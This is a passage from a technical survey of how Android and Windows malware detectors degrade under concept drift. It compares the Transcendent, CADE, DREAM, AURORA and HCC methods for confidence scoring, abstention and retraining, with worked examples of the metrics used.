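With the approximate and inductive variants, F1 on accepted verdicts stayed above 0.8 for two years, which the paper describes as doubling the model's lifespan. Adding a second threshold raised the inductive result from 0.76 to 0.89 and hardly changed the others. This threshold applies to one minus the highest p-value for any other class, so the detector also withholds verdicts on files that would fit another class.

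The F1 scores of zero in the table show that Drebin would have missed all of the withheld malware. Barbero and colleagues conclude from them that every withheld verdict would have been wrong, but the scores don't support that, because F1 is zero whenever a detector catches no malware, however much goodware it classifies correctly.

Many of the withheld verdicts were probably correct. The system withheld about 26 a day on average, which is roughly a fifth of the apps, given the paper's estimate that 15% would be about 20 a day. Only a tenth of the apps were malware, so at least half of those with withheld verdicts were goodware. Drebin raised few false alarms in the earlier date-ordered test, so most of that goodware would probably have received the right verdict.

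The 15% limit implies 20 withheld verdicts a day, which the paper compares with an outside estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day. But the figure of 20 depends on the size of the research sample. A company that receives 2,000 apps a day and withholds verdicts on a fifth of them would have to inspect about 400. Barbero and colleagues also tried thresholds that withheld as few verdicts as possible while keeping F1 at 0.8 or more on the calibration files. The share of withheld verdicts stayed below 10%, but F1 on accepted verdicts declined over time.

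The last column shows the results of setting thresholds on the classifier's probabilities instead of on credibility. They attribute the large gap to the statistical support that p-values provide. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the boundary-based measure. Among files with the same verdict, credibility and a probability calculated from distance to the boundary both rise with that distance, so suitable thresholds on either would accept nearly the same files. Much of the gap may therefore come from where the search placed the thresholds, at least for the inductive variant, which uses a single model.

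Barbero and colleagues reported similar benefits outside Android. On 117,090 Windows programs from 2017, the inductive variant handled a surge of unfamiliar malware in the sixth month by withholding more verdicts, while probability thresholds failed to handle it. On PDF files collected over five weeks in 2012, which showed little drift, probability thresholds worked much better than they had on Android.

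### CADE

A distance-based check needs a distance that reflects how much files differ, and ordinary distances often do this poorly with more than a thousand features. In *CADE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) trained an autoencoder, a type of neural network, to produce a better distance. Its first half, the encoder, compresses each file's features into a short list of numbers, and its second half reconstructs the features from that list. For Android malware, the encoder reduced 1,340 features to seven numbers.

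Training penalises poor reconstruction and also applies a contrastive penalty to pairs of files. If d is the distance between two compressed files and m is a fixed margin, the penalty is:

- d² for two files of the same class
- max(0, m − d)² for two files of different classes

With a margin of 10, two files that are 3 apart add 9 to the penalty if they belong to the same malware family and 49 if they belong to different families. Two files from different families that are 12 apart add nothing. Training therefore pulls each family into a tight group and pushes the groups apart.

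CADE then takes the average position of each class as its centre. Some classes are more spread out than others, so it scales each distance by the median absolute deviation (MAD). To find a class's MAD, one takes the median distance of its training files from the centre, measures how far each file's distance is from that median, and takes the median of those differences, multiplied by a constant. The score of a new file at distance d is:

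A = |d − median distance| / MAD

In a family with a median distance of 1.0 and a MAD of 0.2, a new file at distance 2.0 scores 5. In a looser family with a median of 2.0 and a MAD of 0.5, a file at distance 3.0 scores only 2. CADE flags a file if its score is above 3.5 for every class. Analysts get the flagged files in order of distance from the nearest centre, farthest first.

Yang and colleagues tested CADE on 3,317 malicious Android apps from eight families. They left each family out of the training data in turn and checked whether CADE could find its members among the test files. CADE's average F1 for finding the new family was 0.96, compared with 0.80 for Transcend and 0.72 for an autoencoder without the contrastive penalty. Finding a new family is a different task from finding wrong verdicts. On network traffic with one of three attack types left out, CADE again averaged 0.96 and Transcend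 0.65.

Barbero and colleagues object that this comparison used an arbitrary nonconformity measure and left out Transcend's thresholds. The figures are therefore better evidence about CADE's distances than about the complete Transcend system.

A test of CADE with the security company Blue Hexagon used 20,613 malicious Windows programs from August 2019 to February 2020. Trained on ten malware families, CADE had an F1 score of 0.95 and detected 153 of 160 new families. With 15 training families, its F1 score fell to 0.87. Some new members of known families were farther from their families' old centres than the new families were, so CADE flagged them too. The test counted these as false alarms, although an analyst might well want to see them.

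CADE also shows analysts which features make a file unusual. It looks for a small set of features that, if replaced with the values of a typical member of the nearest class, would bring the file closest to that class's centre. For one app from the FakeDoc family, it picked out 42 features, many related to sending and reading text messages. This matches published accounts of FakeDoc, which signs victims up to paid text-message services.

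CADE needs correctly labelled training files, and it can catch a classifier's errors only if the misclassified files lie far from every known class. Files from a new malware family may meet this condition when the classifier sorts malware into families. The condition is harder to meet when the classifier separates malware from goodware, because new malware that imitates ordinary apps can land close to the centre of the goodware class. Yang and colleagues concentrated on new families and tested changes within existing classes only briefly.

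### DREAM

He, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *DREAM*, tested how well these methods find actual errors. They trained a neural network on Drebin's features to separate malware from goodware, using 4,410 malicious and 43,641 benign apps from 2015 to 2020. They measured each method by the chance that it rated a random wrong verdict as more suspect than a random correct one, with 0.5 being the score expected from guessing.

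| Method | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probability | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Transcendent | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| CADE | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| DREAM | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Over the five years, CADE and Transcendent were on average about as good as the classifier's own probability at separating wrong verdicts from correct ones. By 2020, CADE's score, which measures an app's distance from the known classes, was no better than guessing.

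He and colleagues argue that CADE does poorly because it doesn't use the classifier whose errors it is supposed to find. Their system, DREAM, keeps CADE's autoencoder and contrastive penalty but connects them to the classifier. Some of the numbers in the autoencoder's compressed version of an app represent named behaviours, such as stealing information, remote control or secret downloads. Training penalises errors in these behaviours and differences between the classifier's outputs for an app and for its reconstruction.

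DREAM scores a new app by adding the classifier's uncertainty to a cross-entropy that measures how much the classifier's output changes after an autoencoder reconstructs the app. Suppose the classifier gives an app 98% confidence as goodware. The cross-entropy is 0.10 if the reconstruction also gets 98%, but 0.60 if it gets only 55%. The score thus rises when a confident verdict depends on details that the autoencoder could not reproduce. DREAM doesn't need the training files at this stage, which helps if it runs on a customer's own machines.

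He and colleagues also repeated the test with left-out families on two Android collections, using three classifiers. On the Drebin collection, DREAM's average ranking score was 12% higher than Transcendent's and 16% higher than CADE's. On the newer Malradar collection, it was 11% higher than Transcendent's and 8% higher than CADE's. With the simplest of the three classifiers, CADE did about as well as DREAM.

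DREAM depends on behaviour labels that were taken from threat reports and applied to whole malware families, so they may be wrong for individual apps. Analysts can correct these labels, which DREAM then uses in retraining. DREAM also assumes that reconstructing an unfamiliar file with its autoencoder will change the classifier's verdict. If new malware resembles goodware so closely that the autoencoder reconstructs it as goodware, the classifier will give the same wrong verdict on the original and the reconstruction. To cope better with changes within a class, He and colleagues suggest adding harmless functions to the list of behaviours.

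### Disagreement between models

A system can also look for unfamiliar files by comparing several models' outputs. Li and colleagues tested this idea in their study of 24 Android detectors, where four of the six methods for producing confidence scores average several predictions. These four are variational Bayesian inference, ordinary ensembles, weighted ensembles (which give some networks more influence), and Monte Carlo dropout (which runs one network repeatedly and switches off random units each time).

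If five networks give a file malware scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90, the average is 0.41. That is close enough to 0.5 for the system to withhold its verdict, although the first network alone would have classified the file as goodware with 98% confidence.

Li and colleagues concluded that uncertainty scores help somewhat under drift if defenders trust only verdicts with uncertainty below a chosen threshold. They found variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout promising. The approach assumes that the models will disagree about unfamiliar files, but they all learn from the same old examples and can make the same mistake. Most of the 24 detectors still gave newer apps scores close to 0 or 1.

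Deliberate evasion was a worse problem, because the uncertainty scores could become useless when an attacker altered malware to escape detection without changing what it did. Li and colleagues left open the question of how to measure uncertainty on such files.

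## A thirty-month test of confidence scores in Android malware detectors

Withholding uncertain verdicts helps only if the detector's errors are among them. Herzog and colleagues checked this with AURORA, a set of measures for testing whether confidence scores stay useful as malware changes. They ran ten Android detectors on three years of apps in date order and retrained each one every month. All ten got worse at finding malware, and for every detector, less than a third of a month's errors were among its 400 least confident verdicts.

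These results come from the revised preprint of October 2026, which was still under peer review. An earlier version, submitted to the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, covered four detectors and left out Transcendent. One reviewer found that the paper's code set the threshold for withholding verdicts only once, although the text described monthly updates. Herzog and colleagues then recalculated the threshold results and added six detectors, so older copies contain different figures.

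### The monthly cycle

The test used 224,965 apps from an extended release of Hypercube, the collection by Chow and colleagues. The release keeps the two-scanner rule for malware and leaves out apps with exactly one detection. The detectors trained on 67,953 apps from 2021, then went through the same steps in each month from January 2022 to December 2024:

1. The detector classified the month's apps and gave each verdict a confidence score.
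2. It received the correct labels of 400 apps, chosen because their verdicts had the lowest confidence.
3. It retrained with these labels before the next month began.

The first six months served only to set the threshold for withholding verdicts. The results cover the remaining 30 months, starting in July 2022, and are averages over five runs with different random seeds.

All ten detectors used the same 10,000 features, of the kind Drebin introduced. Three are simple: Drebin, a random forest, and SecSVM, a version of Drebin that limits the weight of any one feature. The others are neural networks or combine several models. They include DeepDrebin, CADE, HCC (which learns to place apps of the same class close together) and DRMD (which learns from rewards for correct verdicts and penalties for wrong ones).

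The test covers sixteen combinations of detector and confidence score. For most detectors, confidence is the probability of the predicted class. HCC and CADE each appear twice, once with this probability and once with a score of their own. CADE's own score is an app's distance from the known groups. HCC's own score, called pseudo-loss, measures how badly an app fits among its nearest labelled neighbours if the detector's verdict is taken as the correct label. Transcendent's credibility score accounts for four of the combinations, because Herzog and colleagues applied its inductive and cross-conformal variants to both Drebin and DeepDrebin.

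### The risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as a detector withholds more of its least confident verdicts. It plots risk against coverage:

coverage = accepted verdicts / all verdicts

risk = wrong accepted verdicts / accepted verdicts

Suppose a detector gives five verdicts with confidence scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and that the first and last are wrong.

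| Verdicts accepted | Coverage | Risk | Risk with the best possible ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Top four | 80% | 25% | 25% |
| Top three | 60% | 33% | 0% |
| Top two | 40% | 50% | 0% |
| Top one | 20% | 100% | 0% |

Withholding the verdict at 0.60 removes an error and lowers the risk to 25%. Stricter thresholds then raise the risk, because they remove correct verdicts while the error at 0.99 remains. A threshold high enough to remove that error would withhold all five verdicts.

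The area under the curve is the average of the five risks, 0.497. With the best possible ranking, which puts both errors last, it would be 0.13. The difference, 0.367, is the excess area (E-AURC in the preprint). The excess area is zero when the score ranks every error below every correct verdict. Herzog and colleagues multiply it by 100 and calculate it separately for each month.

A second measure, failure AUROC, is the ranking score from the DREAM test. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct one. In the example, two errors and three correct verdicts make six pairs. The error at 0.60 ranks below all three correct verdicts and the error at 0.99 ranks below none, so failure AUROC is 3/6, or 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

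If the errors were instead at 0.95 and 0.80, failure AUROC would still be 0.5, but the excess area would fall to 0.217. The excess area gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking because those remain among the accepted verdicts longest. It also depends on how many errors the detector makes, while failure AUROC does not, so failure AUROC is the better measure of whether the ranking itself is getting worse.

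### Detection and error ranking over thirty months

F1 is in percent, so one point equals 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale. The monthly change is the median slope over all pairs of months, which keeps one unusual month from dominating the result.

| Detector and score | Mean F1 | Change in F1 per month | Excess area (×100) | Errors among the 400 least confident | Failure AUROC, first and last six months |
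|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | 43.5 | −0.93 | 5.41 | 30.6% | 0.74, 0.62 |
| RAMDA | 41.5 | −0.89 | 6.15 | 30.1% | 0.62, 0.62 |
| HCC, probability | 39.1 | −1.04 | 5.36 | 27.4% | 0.64, 0.65 |
| HCC, pseudo-loss | 39.1 | −1.04 | 7.12 | 17.2% | 0.62, 0.48 |
| DeepDrebin | 38.5 | −1.23 | 4.53 | 30.3% | 0.72, 0.65 |
| CADE, probability | 38.3 | −0.81 | 7.04 | 21.4% | 0.54, 0.59 |
| CADE, distance | 38.3 | −0.81 | 8.20 | 18.0% | 0.56, 0.51 |
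| TIF | 38.3 | −1.20 | 5.68 | 27.5% | 0.62, 0.63 |
| Random forest | 37.8 | −0.82 | 4.99 | 29.6% | 0.72, 0.64 |
| Drebin | 30.4 | −1.32 | 5.18 | 29.7% | 0.67, 0.65 |
| MalCertain | 29.7 | −1.33 | 6.35 | 28.4% | 0.67, 0.64 |
| SecSVM | 26.8 | −1.61 | 5.61 | 27.4% | 0.64, 0.62 |
| Transcendent on DeepDrebin, cross-conformal | 38.4 | −1.33 | 4.70 | 26.7% | 0.71, 0.61 |
| Transcendent on DeepDrebin, inductive | 37.7 | −1.23 | 4.87 | 25.3% | 0.71, 0.59 |
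| Transcendent on Drebin, cross-conformal | 32.2 | −1.33 | 5.17 | 27.2% | 0.66, 0.63 |
| Transcendent on Drebin, inductive | 31.5 | −1.34 | 5.24 | 27.2% | 0.66, 0.63 |

F1 fell by 0.81 to 1.61 points a month in all sixteen combinations. At those rates, a detector would lose 23 to 47 points from the first month of the results to the last. The slope was negative in all 80 runs, so the decline did not depend on the random seed. F1 also depends on the share of malware among a month's apps, so the slopes may not reflect ageing alone.

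The decline happened even though labels were plentiful. The number of new apps fell from about 5,600 a month to 1,700, so 400 labels a month covered about 7% of them in the busiest months and nearly a quarter in the quietest. Scores were lower with fewer labels. DRMD's mean F1 was 33.1 with 50 labels a month, 36.0 with 100 and 40.2 with 200, and every combination still declined. These runs were separate from the main ones, so the comparison with 400 labels is only approximate.

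DRMD had the highest F1, but DeepDrebin, an ordinary neural network using its own probabilities as confidence scores, had the best error ranking, with the smallest excess area. DeepDrebin was wrong on 4.6% of the more confident half of its verdicts, while a random ranking would give an error rate of about 8.1% at any coverage.

The 400 least confident verdicts contained between 17.2% and 30.6% of the month's errors. Random selection would have found 11.7%, because 400 apps are on average 11.7% of a month's total. A month with 3,400 apps and an error rate of 8.1% would have about 275 errors. An analyst would find about 32 of them by checking 400 random apps, and about 84 by checking DRMD's 400 least confident verdicts. The scores therefore help analysts choose what to check, but about 190 errors would remain among the unchecked verdicts.

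Checking the least confident verdicts beat random selection by a wider margin when analysts could check fewer of them. With 50 checks a month, the best detector, RAMDA, found 7.2% of the errors, nearly five times the 1.5% expected by chance. With 400 checks, the best result was 2.6 times chance. Errors were most common among the least confident verdicts, and each additional batch of checks found fewer.

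Error ranking declined in 13 of the 16 combinations. HCC's pseudo-loss declined the most, with its failure AUROC falling from 0.62 to 0.48. By the end, its wrong verdicts had slightly higher confidence than its correct ones, on average. HCC's ordinary probability stayed at about 0.65 for the same verdicts. If HCC's error ranking fails, a team may therefore be able to repair it by switching scores, without replacing the detector.

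### CADE's most confident errors

When verdicts were ranked by CADE's distance score, 16.8% of the most confident 1% were wrong. In a month with 3,000 apps, that is about five errors in the top 30 verdicts, compared with two or three for a random ranking. The error rate stayed above that of a random ranking until the detector accepted about 35% of its verdicts.

The classifier cannot be the cause, because ranking the same verdicts by its own probability gave an error rate of 9.5% in the top 1%. The likely cause is that CADE's distance score ignores the classifier's verdict. CADE computes the score for every known group (here goodware, each malware family, and malware without a family name) and uses the lowest value. An app at a typical distance from any one group's centre therefore gets a low value and counts as a confident case.

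Suppose a malicious app lies at exactly the typical distance from a known malware family, but the classifier labels it goodware. The label is wrong, but it gets the highest possible confidence because the app looks familiar.

The formula also assigns the highest confidence to apps at the median distance from a centre, not to those closest to the centre. In the earlier example of a family with a median distance of 1.0, an app at the exact centre would score 5, the same as the app at distance 2.0.

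DRMD had a milder form of the problem. The error rate was 13.0% for its most confident 1% of verdicts, but 5.5% for the most confident 10%. With either detector, a threshold that withholds low-confidence verdicts would miss these high-confidence errors.

### How abstention can lower F1

To test abstention, Herzog and colleagues set a new threshold for each combination every month. They pooled the confidence scores from the previous six months and set the threshold at the 2,400th lowest, so that the detector would have withheld an average of 400 verdicts a month. If that score is 0.71, the detector withholds every verdict scoring below 0.71 in the coming month. Setting the threshold requires no labels, and the withheld verdicts did not affect which apps the detector retrained on.

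Abstention lowered F1 on the accepted verdicts in nine of the sixteen combinations. This can happen even if the withheld verdicts have a higher error rate than the accepted ones.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 apps are malware, and a detector catches 40, misses 60 and raises 20 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.50 and its error rate is 8%. It then withholds 100 verdicts: 20 correct detections, 10 misses, 10 false alarms and 60 correct benign verdicts. Because 20% of the withheld verdicts are errors, the error rate among the accepted verdicts falls to 6.7%. But the accepted verdicts include 20 correct detections, 50 misses and 10 false alarms, so F1 falls to 0.40. F1 doesn't count correct benign verdicts, and losing half the correct detections lowers it more than removing 20 errors raises it.

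Abstention can lower F1 on accepted verdicts without making the whole system worse. If an analyst classified all 100 withheld apps correctly, the detector and analyst together would find 50 malicious apps, miss 50 and raise 10 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.63. Herzog and colleagues caution that their measure does not estimate this combined result. The measure matters most to a team that acts on accepted verdicts immediately and leaves the withheld apps waiting.

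| Detector and score | F1, all verdicts | F1, accepted verdicts | Change in points | Share withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | 38.5 | 31.1 | −7.4 | 9.9% |
| Transcendent on DeepDrebin, cross-conformal | 38.4 | 45.4 | +7.0 | 11.4% |
| Drebin | 30.4 | 23.1 | −7.3 | 10.1% |
| Transcendent on Drebin, cross-conformal | 32.2 | 38.2 | +6.1 | 9.9% |
| HCC, probability | 39.1 | 25.8 | −13.3 | 10.2% |
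| HCC, pseudo-loss | 39.1 | 43.2 | +4.1 | 16.2% |
| CADE, probability | 38.3 | 2.7 | −35.5 | 23.6% |
| CADE, distance | 38.3 | 42.5 | +4.2 | 12.7% |
| DRMD | 43.5 | 43.6 | +0.1 | 10.3% |

All four Transcendent combinations gained between 6.0 and 7.0 points, although their 400 least confident verdicts included fewer of the month's errors than those of plain Drebin and DeepDrebin. This is probably because of which verdicts they withheld, since a score that selects only benign verdicts to withhold can remove missed malware without removing any detections.

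When a detector misses a lot of malware, a single credibility threshold tends to withhold mostly benign verdicts. The credibility of a malware verdict depends only on how the app's distance from the decision boundary compares with that of known malware. If 30% of the known malware falls on the benign side of the boundary, every new malware verdict has a credibility of at least 0.3. A benign verdict near the boundary can have a credibility close to zero, because few known benign apps lie there. A threshold on an ordinary probability treats the two sides alike, so it also withholds malware verdicts near the boundary.

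The Transcendent combinations used credibility to choose which apps to label, so they retrained on different data from plain Drebin and DeepDrebin, which makes the comparison inexact. Transcendent did not slow the decline in F1, and its ranking of errors worsened faster than the plain detectors' did.

CADE's loss of 35.5 points is partly due to tied scores. When many verdicts have the same probability, a threshold either accepts or withholds all of them. CADE's threshold missed its target of 400 by an average of 49%, even in the months used to set it.

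### Analyst workload under a moving threshold

A threshold set on past scores does not guarantee analysts a steady workload. Thirteen combinations withheld fewer apps than the target on average, and in twelve of these the shortfall grew over time. The other three withheld too many. HCC with pseudo-loss sent analysts 570 apps a month, and CADE sent 462 with its distance score and 993 with its probability.

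Herzog and colleagues compared the moving threshold, which used a six-month window, with a fixed threshold from the first half of 2022 and a threshold recalculated each month from all earlier scores. For the median combination, the monthly workload typically differed from 400 apps by 148 with the moving threshold, 257 with the fixed threshold and 205 with the threshold based on all earlier scores.

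The fixed threshold did worst partly because it withholds verdicts on a roughly constant share of apps if the scores do not change. When the number of new apps falls by two thirds, so does the number sent to analysts. DeepDrebin withheld verdicts on 104 apps a month with the fixed threshold and 333 with the moving one.

The moving threshold kept closer to the target, but mean F1 on accepted verdicts was 31.5, compared with 34.1 for the fixed threshold, because most detectors withheld more verdicts and lost more detections. The same seven combinations gained from abstention under all three threshold methods.

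The workload is the only one of these measures that a team can monitor without labels, but a steady workload is weak evidence that a detector is still working well. DeepDrebin's workload showed almost no trend relative to the target, yet its failure AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.65.

### Better results on other collections

Herzog and colleagues tested Drebin, DeepDrebin, HCC, CADE and Transcendent on three older collections, and the results were better than those on Hypercube. On APIGraph, which has apps from 2013 to 2018, F1 was nearly flat, changing by no more than 0.12 points a month. On a collection from AndroZoo covering 2020 and 2021, F1 rose in almost every case. On the Transcendent collection, F1 fell in 27 of 40 cases, but never by more than 0.55 points a month.

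Confidence scores also worked much better on the older collections. With 400 labels a month, DeepDrebin's least confident verdicts on APIGraph contained 70.6% of the errors, compared with the 11.8% expected by chance. Abstention raised F1 for DeepDrebin and all the Transcendent combinations on every older collection and at every label budget. The low figures on Hypercube therefore do not reflect a general limit of confidence scores.

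Some of the difference may come from APIGraph's stricter labelling rule, which favours malware that is easy to recognise. The detectors' training methods also differed between the collections, so the results do not isolate the effect of newer malware.

Even on the older collections, a detector could have a good F1 but unreliable confidence scores. With 50 labels a month on the AndroZoo collection, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.81 points a month while its failure AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.46. With 400 labels a month on the same collection, HCC had the highest F1, 84.5, but when it abstained based on pseudo-loss, its F1 on the verdicts it accepted fell to 51.2.

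In *DRMD*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025) found that abstention clearly helped on Hypercube itself. Without retraining, removing the 400 least confident verdicts each month raised their detector's F1, averaged over time (the area under time), from 0.61 to 0.75. With 400 new labels a month, doing so raised it from 0.77 to 0.86. In AURORA, however, abstention left DRMD's F1 almost unchanged.

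The two tests used different data. McFadden and colleagues used an earlier release that ended in 2023 and counted an app as malware only if four scanners detected it. That requirement probably removed many of the hardest cases. They also picked the 400 verdicts at the end of each month instead of setting a threshold in advance. This is unlikely to explain the gain, because when Herzog and colleagues tried the same approach, F1 on accepted verdicts was on average 1.8 points lower than with their moving threshold.

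AURORA also left out one of DRMD's main features, the option to withhold a verdict. McFadden and colleagues trained a version with this option, rewarding it for withholding wrong verdicts and penalizing it for withholding correct ones. In one setting without retraining, it withheld verdicts on about 53 apps a month and had an F1 over time of 0.67. The version without this option reached 0.63 when its 50 least confident verdicts were removed. Herzog and colleagues switched the option off to test all detectors in the same way, so their result provides little evidence about detectors trained to abstain.

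### Limits of the test

Herzog and colleagues tested only Android malware detectors that use Drebin's features, and their main results come from one version of one collection. They do not claim that the differences between detectors are statistically significant. Their simulated analysts supply correct labels at the end of each month, which real analysts often cannot do. They also tested adapted forms of HCC and CADE. For example, they trained HCC without the malware family labels that the original uses.

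A later rerun with the same settings reproduced the results for HCC, TIF and MalCertain exactly, but not those for Drebin, DeepDrebin, the random forest, SecSVM, DRMD and RAMDA, because the researchers had not kept the version of the training code they used. Others can recalculate the measures from the recorded verdicts and scores but may not be able to train the same models again. Small differences between these detectors therefore deserve little weight.

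Lorenzo Cavallaro, one of the preprint's three authors, also co-wrote Transcendent, Hypercube and TIF. An independent replication would be valuable because Transcendent gained most from abstention in this test. However, the preprint also reports a result unfavourable to Transcendent, its faster decline in error ranking.

One reviewer of the earlier version asked whether labelling low-confidence apps improves the next model, and the revision leaves that question open. Error ranking shows only whether a low-confidence verdict is likely to be wrong. Training on an app the detector already classifies correctly may improve it a lot, while training on 50 near-identical errors may improve it little more than training on one. To measure the benefit of choosing uncertain apps, the researchers would also have had to retrain each detector on 400 randomly chosen apps a month, which they did not do.

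## Retraining malware detectors

In the thirty-month test, all ten detectors kept getting worse despite monthly retraining. In other tests, adding a small number of new labels each month restored much of the performance an ageing detector had lost. The results depend on when a team retrains, which files its analysts label and how it checks a new model before release.

The simplest policy is to retrain on a fixed schedule, such as once a month, although detectors do not age at a constant rate. A team can instead run a drift test on incoming files and retrain only when the test detects drift, but this helps only if the test responds to changes that affect the detector's verdicts. Active learning reduces the labeling work. As in the thirty-month test, the team uses the detector's scores to choose which files analysts label, then retrains on those files. A team can combine active learning with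 either a schedule or a drift test.

### One retraining cycle

1. The team collects the period's files with the detector's verdicts and scores, and records when each file first appeared.
2. It selects files for labelling, up to its budget. Some should be random, because a selection of uncertain files cannot show how often the detector is wrong overall.
3. Analysts label the selected files as malware or goodware. Some methods also need the name of the malware family.
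4. The team adds the new labels to its training data and trains a new model, either from scratch or by continuing to train the old one.
5. It runs the old and new models on the latest files that have labels, which it has kept out of training.
6. It releases the new model if the results are good enough. It also keeps the old model ready, so that it can roll back if the new one causes trouble.

The newest labelled files are the most useful for both training and testing, but the same file cannot be used for both. A team can test a model trained without the latest month and then train a final version that includes it, but the released version then differs slightly from the tested one. If labels take three months to arrive, even the final version's newest training data is three months old at release.

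### Choosing files under a label budget

*Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023) introduced HCC, one of the detectors in the thirty-month test. In the paper's experiments, a detector trained on one year of Android apps and not retrained fell from an F1 of 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. Over seven years, such a detector missed an average of 38% of the malware.

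Chen and colleagues' method starts from a weakness in CADE, which trains an encoder to place each malware family in its own tight group. CADE treats two malware families as being as different from each other as malware is from benign apps, so the encoder isn't trained to place a new family near other malware. Chen and colleagues trained an encoder of this kind on benign apps and two malware families, then gave it apps from a third family, Admogo. The encoder placed about half of them in or near the benign region.

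HCC uses hierarchical contrastive learning, which sets three distances instead of two. With a fixed margin m, training pushes the encoder towards these rules:

- Two malicious apps from the same family should be as close together as possible.
- Two benign apps, or two malicious apps from different families, should be at most m apart.
- A benign app and a malicious app should be at least 2m apart.

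All malware then forms one large cluster that contains a smaller cluster for each family. When the researchers repeated the test, the encoder placed the Admogo apps among the other malware, although it had never been trained on that family.

The system chooses apps for analysts to label by their pseudo-loss, a score for how badly a new app fits the detector's classification of it. It pairs the new app with training apps and averages the penalties for breaking the distance rules. In a simplified version, an app classified as benign should lie within 10 of benign training apps and at least 20 from malicious ones, and the penalty is the amount by which a distance misses its limit. Suppose a new app classified as benign lies 14 from each of two benign apps and 9 from each of two malicious ones. The benign pairs are 4 too far apart and the malicious pairs are 11 too close, so the average penalty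 is 7.5. Another app with the same classification, 6 from the benign apps and 23 from the malicious ones, has a penalty of zero. Analysts would label the first app before the second.

As with CADE, malware that lands in the middle of the benign cluster is likely to go unnoticed, because its pseudo-loss is close to zero.

The researchers also compared continuing to train an old model with retraining from scratch. The two methods work about equally well for image classification, but continued training could work much better for malware, probably because a few hundred new labels have little influence among tens of thousands of old ones when training starts from scratch.

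In the main test, the researchers trained the first model on apps from 2012. Each month until the end of 2018, they added 200 labels, updated the model and tested it on the next month's apps. The best earlier active-learning method missed 14% of the malware and raised false alarms on 0.86% of the goodware. HCC missed 9% and raised false alarms on 0.48%. In one setting, it matched the performance of earlier methods with an eighth of the labels. On a newer collection from 2019 to 2021, its F1 was 9.0% to 16.5% higher than that of the best earlier method, depending on the label budget.

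One reason for the gain was that HCC, unlike the earlier method, selected apps from the family that accounted for the most missed malware. The model therefore recovered quickly after a sudden rise in misses.

The main test used the APIGraph collection, which has a strict labelling rule, and assumed that analysts name the family of every malicious app before the next month begins. HCC did much worse on Hypercube, where it had no family names, but the tests differ in too many other ways to show how much of the gap comes from the missing names.

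### Retraining when a drift test fires

In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) examined whether drift tests could replace constant retraining. They used 23,190 malicious Android apps from five families. The models had to tell two malware families apart, rather than separate malware from benign apps. For each of the 20 ordered pairs of families, the researchers sorted one family's apps by date into batches of 50 and kept a fixed set of 50 apps from the other family as a control.

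They compared three drift tests:

- A one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary around most of the apps in one batch. The test divides the number of apps outside the boundary by the number inside. If 5 of 50 apps are outside, the ratio is 5/45, or 0.11. If 15 of the next 50 are outside, it is 15/35, or 0.43. With a threshold of 0.2, the change of 0.32 triggers retraining.
- A k-means variant sorts the apps from two neighbouring batches into clusters and measures how well separated the clusters are. Each app gets a silhouette score of (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. If a is 2 and b is 8, the score is 0.75. The test fires if the average score changes sharply from one pair of batches to the next.
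- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) converts the apps in two neighbouring batches with a mathematical function, called a kernel, and measures the distance between the two averages. The kernel makes the averages reflect the whole spread of the data. To find out whether the distance is larger than chance would produce, the test shuffles the apps between the batches many times and counts how often the shuffled batches are at least as far apart.

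The table gives the results for a small neural network, averaged over the 20 pairs. For each drift test, the researchers used a middle setting from those with the best trade-off between accuracy and number of retrainings.

| Policy | Accuracy | Retrainings saved |
|---|---|---|
| Train once | 0.825 | all |
| Retrain at every batch | 0.967 | none |
| Retrain when the one-class SVM fires | 0.949 | over 65% |
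| Retrain when the k-means test fires | 0.948 | over 58% |
| Retrain when MMD fires | 0.938 | over 69% |

All three drift tests kept most of the benefit of constant retraining. The one-class SVM needed by far the least computing time because it learns a new boundary only after detecting drift.

The accuracy figures understate the effect of ageing because the same 20 control apps made up half of every test. If the model classified all of those correctly, an overall accuracy of 82.5% means it recognised only 65% of the changing family. On the same assumption, it recognised about 90% with the one-class SVM and 93% with constant retraining.

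Other parts of the design made the results look better than a team could expect. The researchers tuned each model on the same apps they used to test it, and they describe the outcome as an upper bound. They also chose the settings of the drift tests after seeing the results. Each batch in those tests contained a single malware family. The tests themselves need no labels, but a team would need labels to sort its incoming files that way.

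The comparison also does not show whether the timing of the alarms matters. A drift test that avoids 65% of the retrainings triggers one at about every third batch. Berruz Chungata and colleagues did not test retraining at every third batch regardless of drift, which would require about as many retrainings. The evidence for an earlier version of the k-means method has the same gap. Kalný and colleagues report that Mishra and Stamp trained about 40% fewer models with it and stayed within 0.5% of the accuracy of periodic retraining.

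A test that compares only neighbouring batches, as MMD does here, can also miss a slow change, because each step may be too small to trigger an alarm. In *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, Alharbi and Syed (2026) plan to avoid this in a test on Windows files by comparing every week with the same reference period. To judge drift tests more fairly, they also propose measuring how many weeks pass between a significant fall in performance and the alarm. They would compare this delay with that of a trigger based on measured performance, with both triggers set to raise the same number of false alarms.

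### Decay and recovery on Windows files

An early study of Windows malware suggested that drift was slow. For *Measuring the speed of the Red Queen's Race*, Harang and Ducau (2018) collected three million files a month from January 2017 to April 2018. They trained a separate neural network on each month's files and recorded its confidence on files from every later month.

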